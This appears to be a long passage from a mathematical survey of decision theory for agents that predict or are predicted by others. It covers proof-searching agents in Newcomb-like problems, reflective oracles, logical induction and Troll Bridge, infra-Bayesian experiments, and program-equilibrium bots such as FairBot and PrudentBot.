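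This makes the agent depend much less on outside help. The modeller can find a sufficient n by counting nested boxes in the formulas for the problem, without working out which action is best. For any finite list of problems, the largest n that any of them needs is sufficient for all of them. A program that always outputs the same action cannot get the best outcome on every problem if the problems have different best actions.

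But no n is large enough for every problem. In the left-and-right example, n = 2 is enough to prove that the targeted agent goes left, so an agent with that axiom goes right and gets the best outcome. One can then build a new problem that targets the agent with n = 2, and an agent needs a higher n to do well on it. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove even the weakest of these axioms.

### When the predictor searches for proofs

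A provably extensional problem in effect runs the agent and uses only its action to determine the outcome. Newcomb's predictor might instead search for a proof, and fill the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. The formula for this problem has the agent's action inside the provability operator, and the problem is no longer extensional. For example, a program that always takes one box and a program that does so if PA is consistent both take one box, but PA can prove this only of the first. The first program therefore gets $1,000,000, and the second gets nothing.

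Fallenstein and Soares tested the proof-searching agent on this problem with a computer program that evaluates formulas of GL. The result differed from the answer they had already worked out on a whiteboard, and they then found a mistake in their proof. The agent takes its default action, whatever that is. The simplest version of the agent searches for proofs in PA and considers taking one box before taking two. Even if its default is to take one box, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, because PA cannot prove that the agent will take only one.

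Stronger axioms cannot fix this in general. Herreshoff helped to work out a pair of problems with the same two actions, a and b. One problem gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes a, and the other if PA proves that the agent takes b. A program that always takes the right action succeeds on either problem alone, but no modal agent succeeds on both.

To see why, suppose PA were inconsistent. Every boxed statement would then be true. A modal agent mentions its universe only inside boxes, so it would take the same action in both problems. PA can prove this. If PA also proved that the agent takes a in one problem and b in the other, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot do that, so the agent fails on at least one of the problems.

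The pair is a more serious limit than the problems built against particular agents. For any finite list of provably extensional problems, one strong enough axiom lets a single agent get the best outcome on all of them. But no modal agent can get the best outcome on both problems in the pair, whatever axioms it uses, even though neither problem is aimed at a particular agent.

### Agent simulates predictor

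More computing power can leave an agent worse off. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which this happens, and Slepnev posted a formal version in May 2011. The agent has enough computing power to simulate its predictor in full, so it can work out what is in the opaque box. It treats the contents as a fact that does not depend on its own choice, which makes taking both boxes look $1,000 better. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can prove from the agent's code that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

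*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* contains a precise model with two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough to prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true. One party has more computing power and searches all proofs in PA, while the other has stronger axioms but searches only ZFC proofs up to some large length N. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the action named in the first proof it finds.

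| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| all proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | one box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all proofs in PA | both boxes | $1,000 |

When the agent has the stronger axioms, PA can prove what the agent does by following its finite search step by step. ZFC can prove that PA will do this and that the result will be correct, so ZFC can also prove that the box is full if and only if the agent takes one box. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and, assuming ZFC is consistent, no proof of anything higher. It takes one box, and because PA proves that it does, the box contains the money.

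With the systems swapped, the predictor's search is the finite one, so PA can prove the result of that search instead. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, which is the payoff the agent looks for first, so the agent takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and proves no higher payoff for either action, so the agent still takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

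The trouble arises even without a limit on proof length. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's in which neither party has such a limit. One party has ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle. The other has weaker axioms but a more powerful oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use the ordinary one. The results are the same as with limited proofs. An agent with ZFC and the ordinary oracle takes one box and gets the million, while an agent with the more powerful oracle takes both and finds the opaque box empty.

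None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, because the predictor's verdict depends on what it can prove about the agent's code, and a program that just outputs "one box" would get the million. It is less clear whether the agent makes a mistake. A commenter observed that the agent's proof system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so someone could defend taking both boxes. The same commenter still found it worrying that PA proves "taking one box pays nothing" but not "taking one box pays $1,000,000", although both are true as material conditionals because the agent does not take one box. An agent that finds one payoff for each action therefore has no sign that anything is wrong.

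Another proposal was to let the agent prove that relying on any proof longer than N will earn it only $1,000. The reply was that finding a long proof does no damage, and the agent loses the million only because it acts on what it finds. Existing versions of the agent could not disregard a proof once they had found it. Nesov suggested that the agent could decide early, using few of its resources, so that a weaker predictor has a chance to work out what it will do. To do this, the agent would need a rule for when to stop thinking, chosen before it knew how powerful its predictor was.

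## How can a program assign probabilities in a world that contains or predicts it?

A proof-searching agent can use a statement only once it has proved it. Slepnev's oracle agent gives up if it cannot prove a payoff for each of its actions, however strong the other evidence is. An agent whose opponent runs a long, unfamiliar program may have good reason to think that the opponent will probably cooperate, but a proof search cannot use that probabilistic judgement. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, likewise says that such an agent may need graded confidence before any proof is available.

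Expected utility handles degrees of confidence easily when the agent is outside the world it is predicting. This becomes harder when the world runs the agent's own program, because the agent then has to predict other programs that may be predicting it. If each does this by running the other, neither finishes.

No other computable method works in every case either. For any program that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run this predictor and then output whichever bit the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor does no better than a coin flip at any step, even though an ordinary computer program generates the sequence.

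An agent that does manage to predict itself with certainty runs into the earlier problem of conditioning on actions that have probability zero.

### Evidence from a sequence of choices

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, start with the last problem. Their agent lives inside its environment and alternates between acting and observing. The environment has a hidden state s, which can include facts about the agent that the agent does not know. A probability model μ covers the hidden state, the observations and the agent's own actions. It must give every action positive probability in every hidden state, so that the agent can condition on any action. The model is deliberately inaccurate here, because the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

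Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the next observation. The value of an action is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e))

where the last term is the value of continuing with the agent's policy. The decision theories differ in the probability they use for P(e):

- Action-evidential: μ(e | h, a), which treats the next action as evidence.
- Policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, π), which also treats the agent's planned future actions, π, as evidence.
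- Causal: μ(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) is an intervention on the next action.

When the agent considers an action a, its beliefs about the hidden state s stay at μ(s | h) under the causal rule but change to μ(s | h, a) under the action-evidential rule. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory (CDT) has only one sequential version, because interventions on future actions provide no evidence about what comes before them.

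The evidential and causal rules lead to different choices in a version of Newcomb's problem that adds a contract. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the agent signs, the predictor will predict that it takes one box. If it doesn't sign, the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

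| Policy | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal agent pays $300,000 for a contract that makes it take one box, while both evidential agents take one box without a contract. If the causal agent had started out more than 69.9% confident that the box was full, it would have refused to sign and taken both boxes.

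The two evidential rules give different answers in a medical example. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes kittens attractive. Seeing a doctor lowers utility by 4 and cures the parasite, while an untreated infection lowers it by 10. If they skip the doctor, healthy agents always meet a kitten and infected agents meet one 20% of the time. Petting the kitten raises utility by 1, but infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy agents only 20%, so an evidential agent treats petting as a sign of infection and plans not to do it. Under the action-evidential rule, skipping the doctor has an expected utility of about −4.3, so the agent goes. Under the policy-evidential rule, the plan not to pet kittens already counts as evidence of health, which raises the expected utility of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so the agent does not go.

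That second figure depends on the formal model including a second action in every history, even when the agent has already fallen ill and has nothing left to decide. The model makes this idle action a coin toss, so conditioning on a complete policy halves the weight of the histories in which the agent fell ill without meeting a kitten. Without the idle action, not going would be worth about −5.1, and both evidential agents would go to the doctor.

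Causal values also depend on where the modeller places uncertainty. A modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state into random events without changing the probability of any observable history. This leaves the evidential rules' advice unchanged but can change the causal rule's advice. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. They also concede that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between two copies of a program.

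### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Matching Pennies shows why a probability model alone does not end the regress. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first would have predicted tails and played it too. No pair of choices is consistent. A halting oracle does not help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and the opponent also has an oracle.

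Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device. A query consists of a program M, which may toss coins and call the oracle O, and a number p. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. For any M that is sure to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
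- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This exception is what prevents a contradiction in the following program, which asks what it will probably return and then does the opposite:

```
def liar():
    return 1 - O(liar, 0.5)
```

If `liar` returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer 1 and `liar` would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer 0 and `liar` would always return 1. So `liar` must return 1 exactly half the time, which happens when the oracle tosses a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all such programs at once.

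An agent can use this oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let W(a) be the world with the agent's action set to a, and let utilities lie between 0 and 1. The programmer writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

and the agent returns O(E, ½). If action 0 has utility 0.20 and action 1 has utility 0.15, E returns 1 with probability 0.475. That is below one half, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the better action. The agent never has to run its opponents, so there is no infinite loop.

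When several such agents play a game together, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

These agents follow CDT because W(a) changes one action and leaves the others unchanged. Two identical copies therefore defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One could instead force the oracle's answer to the agent's query wherever the query occurs, and the copies would then cooperate. But this change would not affect an opponent that reaches the same answer through a different query, much like Nesov's `agent2`. One also cannot always adjust the other answers to match. For example, if a program always returns 1, no reflective oracle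 can answer that it probably returns 0.

### Agents that learn about one another

Agents in a long game usually have to learn how their opponents play. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each policy its opponents might follow, and updates it as they act. It learns to predict them if its prior gives their actual policies positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the opponents are also Bayesian agents, because the best policy against a class of opponents is often too complex to belong to that class.

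*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which every policy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these policies also has this form. But adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

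Reflective oracles allow a much larger class, which contains every computable policy and the best replies to reasonable priors over the class itself. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can print a series of guesses at its answers that converge on the right ones, though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Their main result concerns agents that do not know what game they are in. Such agents can fail to learn if they simply maximise expected utility, because they may avoid an action that looks dangerous and never find out that it is safe. Thompson sampling avoids this by having the agent pick one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, act on it for a while, then pick again. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best reply approaches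 1.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, repaired gaps in this work and proved convergence for ordinary Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. They also question the theorems' assumption that every player uses the same reflective oracle. Humans have to cut off their reasoning about each other somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how they do it. But sharing an oracle means that all players cut off their reasoning in the same way, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify that. They think the assumption is more plausible for an agent predicting itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture.

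Agents with the same kind of oracle can also cooperate where a causal agent would defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis covers a whole universe, including the agent, so an agent that learns its own action can change its beliefs about what others do. The agents evaluate actions evidentially, and two copies cooperate in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

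The most ambitious version starts, like AIXI, with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. If two agents in a universe run similar programs, its description can reuse most of the first program for the second. The prior therefore favours universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment under this prior.

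They also prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents come to play approximately what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to everyone else's. The policy may not be nearly best in fact, because experience may never correct a false belief about an action the agent does not take.

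Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that makes no choices. Earlier work had shown that the standard universal predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it when the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Kusum's predictor uses a reflective oracle and belongs to its own class of hypotheses. To show that it learns the pattern, she builds a rival that predicts the repeated bits correctly and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. The rival also belongs to the class, so its total advantage, measured by the logarithm of the probability each assigned to what happened, can never exceed a fixed bound, which is larger when the program that describes the rival's rule is longer. If the predictor kept getting the repeated bits wrong, the rival's advantage would grow without limit.

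### Prices for unproved statements

Reflective oracles supply probabilities for what programs will do, but a computer cannot consult them. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Math for AI safety* compares it to a stock market. Each day, every statement φ has a price between 0 and 1, while a slow process keeps publishing new theorems. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true, so its price serves as a probability.

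Prices form a logical inductor if no trader, meaning an efficient program that buys and sells shares, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if a theorem's price stayed at 0.6 forever, a trader could keep buying its shares for less than they are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute prices that meet this condition, though far too slowly for practical use. The prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability.

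Logical inductors also handle self-reference much as a reflective oracle does. For each day n, there is a statement equivalent to "this statement's price on day n is below one half". If the price were clearly below one half, the statement would be true and worth buying. If the price were above one half, the statement would be false and worth selling. Over time, the prices of these statements approach one half.

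One can turn an inductor into an agent by using its prices to estimate the payoff conditional on each action, then taking the action with the highest estimate. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent can choose wrongly even without a spurious proof. If it starts out believing that taking the $10 bill pays nothing, it takes the $5 bill every time, so bets on what happens if it takes the $10 bill are always called off. No trader can profit from correcting the mistake, so the belief can last forever.

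The usual remedy is exploration. On a small fraction of days, which the inductor cannot predict, the agent takes an action it does not think best. The bets are then settled and the estimates improve. But the agent learns only what follows when it explores, which may differ from what would follow if it chose the same action deliberately. Slepnev raised a similar objection to making an agent slightly random.

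The Troll Bridge problem is built around this difference. Staying on one side of a bridge is worth 0 and crossing is worth 10, but if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. An agent that initially expects a low payoff from crossing will cross only when it explores. Every crossing then ends in an explosion, which confirms its expectation, even though crossing on purpose would have been safe.

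Removing exploration does not solve the problem. In a version Abram Demski has written about, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so crossing is safe. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and crosses only if crossing has a higher expected payoff than not crossing. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

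1. Suppose PA proves P. If PA is consistent, the agent expects −10 from crossing and stays where it is.
2. So if PA proves P and the agent crosses anyway, PA must be inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10, as P says.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if P is provable, then P. By Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the agent never crosses.

The chicken rule does not help. If PA proves that the agent won't cross, the rule makes it cross, and PA can prove that as well. PA is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge in this case too and the argument still works.

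A logical inductor's prices approach 1 for every theorem, so an agent built on one is vulnerable to the same reasoning. Its behaviour in practice depends on how it prices bets about an action it hardly ever takes. P, the statement that the bridge collapses if the agent crosses, is true because the agent doesn't cross, so it doesn't show whether the bridge would have held.

### Planning for the worst case

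The approaches so far all end with a single probability for each outcome. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets an agent leave some probabilities open. In Kusum's sequence, an agent may know that every second bit repeats the one before but have no basis for predicting the rest. It can represent this with the set of all probability distributions that fit what it knows. It then finds each policy's lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, and picks the policy for which this is highest.

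The full theory attaches a scale factor λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0 to each distribution μ. If f gives the payoff of every possible history, the value of a policy π is

value(π) = min (λ × E_μ[f] + b)

where the minimum runs over the members of a set Ψ(π). The offsets matter when the agent learns something. Suppose a fair coin decides what happens, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent considers two distributions. Under A, tails would pay 1. Under B, tails would pay 0. Before the toss, a plan that earns x_A or x_B on heads has a worst case of

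min(0.5 + 0.5x_A, 0.5x_B)

The second term is never larger, so the agent should plan for B. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent discarded the tails branch, it would compare x_A with x_B and might abandon its plan. The infra-Bayesian update instead adds the payoff from the missed branch to the offset, which is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. B remains the worst case, and the agent keeps the plan it made before the toss.

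Since the set Ψ(π) can vary with π, the agent can represent a predictor that reads its policy. Kosoy and Appel also found a way to do this with environments that do not read the policy at all. In Newcomb's problem, one environment has a full opaque box and another an empty one. If the agent's choice contradicts the prediction, the environment gives it an infinite reward:

| | Full box | Empty box | Worst case |
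|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward is never the worst case, so false predictions drop out of the comparison and the agent takes one box.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from May 2026, describes the first working implementation for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. As a check, the researchers gave the agent a set with only one member, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments.

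In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent took one box with probability p, and the predictor read p and had accuracy α. The probability of a one-box prediction was q = p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, and the average payoff was 10q + 1 − p. Substituting for q gives

p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

so one-boxing is best when α exceeds 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best policy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that maximised Env(policy) would have done the same.

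A second experiment tested the worst-case rule. An agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms that paid 1 or 0. The first arm's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8. These chances could change at every step, perhaps set by an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of specific values in those ranges did worse in their worst cases. However, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have pulled the second arm every time.

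In the third experiment, the agent had to learn which of two arms was better. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. Each Bayesian agent started with a probability that the world was risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent used no such probability. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less an agent could expect to earn than one that knew which world it was in. The table shows the Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected payoff.

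| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling did little better with the wrong prior. Their catastrophe rate was 64.5% and their median regret was 595.2. With the right prior, the Bayesian agent that maximised expected payoff matched the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundredth of the infra-Bayesian agent's, whose caution led it to pull the worse arm about 99 times in 100.

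The Bayesian agent could have avoided disaster even with an inaccurate prior. The regret figures imply that, in a risky world, each pull of the better arm had a 1% chance of losing 1,000. If the agent assigns probability r to being in a risky world, it expects 0.7 − 10r from the better arm and 0.3 from the other, so it should avoid the better arm once r exceeds 4%. The agent did badly with a prior of 1%, but with a prior of 5% it would have been cautious from the beginning.

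## What can programs achieve when they read each other's code?

Most of the agents in the previous section predicted one another by learning from past behaviour or by consulting an oracle. A player who can read her opponent's program has more to go on. In a program game, the players do not choose actions directly. Each submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and the outputs are the players' actions:

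```
def program_game(p1, p2):
    a1 = p1(source(p2))
    a2 = p2(source(p1))
    return payoff1(a1, a2), payoff2(a1, a2)
```

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which two players submit programs instead of choosing actions, so neither can gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program equilibrium* (2004), with Internet markets in mind, where software acts for people. He used John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be compared with other files. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 had already studied the same setting. Binmore had also suggested letting players exchange their code before a game, though he still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

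The examples below use these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where C stands for cooperating and D for defecting:

| | Other player plays C | Other player plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Play C | 3 | 0 |
| Play D | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so when the players choose actions, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

### Cooperating with copies

The simplest program that changes this is CliqueBot, which gets its own source code by quining:

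```
def clique_bot(opponent):
    if opponent == MY_SOURCE:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and earns at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. In the earlier program `twin`, the modeller made both players run the same code, whereas here each player can submit any program and has a reason to match the other.

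However, CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If one player adds a comment to the code or writes it in another language, both programs defect. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

Programs that compare texts can support many other outcomes. Suppose the players agree that player 1 will always cooperate and player 2 will defect half the time. Player 1 averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and player 2 averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. Each submits a program that does its part if the other program has the expected text and defects otherwise. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1, so this unequal agreement is also an equilibrium.

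Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, and each player gets at least her minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the best she can do when the others try to keep her payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1.

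Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always halt. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allowed general programs and reduced the payoffs according to how long the programs ran.

### FairBot

A program that ran its opponent and copied it would be less particular than CliqueBot, but two such programs would run each other forever. FairBot looks for a proof instead:

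```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(fair_bot) == C":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Slepnev devised this program, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues built a theory around it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They call an agent unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves only true statements, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does.

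It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. If both cooperate, each could have had a proof that the other would. If both defect, neither found a proof. Both stories look consistent, but Löb's theorem rules out the second. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
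2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves both A and B, each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. The ladder of levels from the discussion of provability logic gives the same answer. A is true at a level if B is true at every lower level, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Level 0 has no levels below it, so both are true there, and therefore at level 1, and so on.

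The derivation relies on what the programs do when they find a proof, not on how they are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate even when they use different axioms, provided both sets include enough shared arithmetic.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and illustrate it with a cold virus. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading the infection.

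Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The second test needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency.

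CooperateBot fails the second test, while FairBot and PrudentBot pass both. The payoffs to the program on the left are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent needs to test its opponent against a third program, or do something similar, to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Consider an agent whose action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA can prove the same about CooperateBot, so the agent must cooperate with both.

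PrudentBot is still not the best program against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that PA can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot earns 3 against it and PrudentBot earns 1. Barasz and colleagues find the same pattern among all modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. If two modal agents act differently towards a third, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

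### Finite proof budgets

No computer can search every proof, so FairBot as written above cannot run. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) defines a version that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none.

The programs can cooperate even on a limited budget, although the budget seems to rule this out. Each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate. That proof seems to require a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on until the budget runs out. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, every one of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

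The two programs cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". If PA proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

The proof of cooperation fits within the budget because it uses one general argument for all large k, then substitutes the particular value of k. It does not retrace either program's search. A budget of a million takes only 20 digits to write in binary, so the budget grows much faster than the proof.

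The programs need not be alike either. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The proof can have at most k symbols plus an allowance, G, that increases with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once k is large enough for both. The theorem does not give the value of k required.

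Critch sees a challenge to causal decision theory (CDT) here. If two FairBots print their answers at the same moment in separate rooms, causal reasoning favours printing D, as in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch answers that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so the better outcome was never available. This challenge concerns the moment of printing, but when players submit their programs earlier, each program's text does affect what the other program does. A follower of CDT who expects to face FairBot can therefore submit FairBot too, for ordinary causal reasons.

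### Running the opponent

Proofs about an opponent may be out of reach when its code is hard to interpret, as with a large neural network. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to run the opponent without an endless regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε:

```
def grounded_fair_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return opponent(grounded_fair_bot)
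```

When two copies meet, each usually runs the other, which usually runs the first again. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 50. The last run returns C and all the earlier ones copy it, so both programs cooperate.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose one player instead submits a program that defects with probability d. Her opponent simulates this program with probability 1 − ε, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)d. In this game the opponent's cooperation is worth 3 to her and her own defection is worth 1. Her average payoff is therefore

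3 × (1 − (1 − ε)d) + d = 3 − (2 − 3ε)d

This never exceeds 3 if ε is at most 2/3. A larger ε makes defection profitable, because the opponent too often cooperates without checking.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, in which tit-for-tat cooperates. He uses the same idea to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played only once.

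*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, although they work in very different ways. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, since it either copies FairBot or cooperates outright. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and so would make its own conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, that proof exists. The simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot's second test has to be relaxed slightly to accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

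A single simulation may not be enough to deter cheating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run returns the $4. If player 2's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, at random, it receives the money with probability 0.75 and then keeps $3 on average. Its expected payoff is $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning the $4. If player 1's program instead runs it twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4, player 2 no longer gains by sometimes keeping everything.

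### Three players and a lawyer

With three players, each program may need to run two others, each of which runs two more. If ε is below one half, the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues show that they then finish with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 11% when ε = 0.1.

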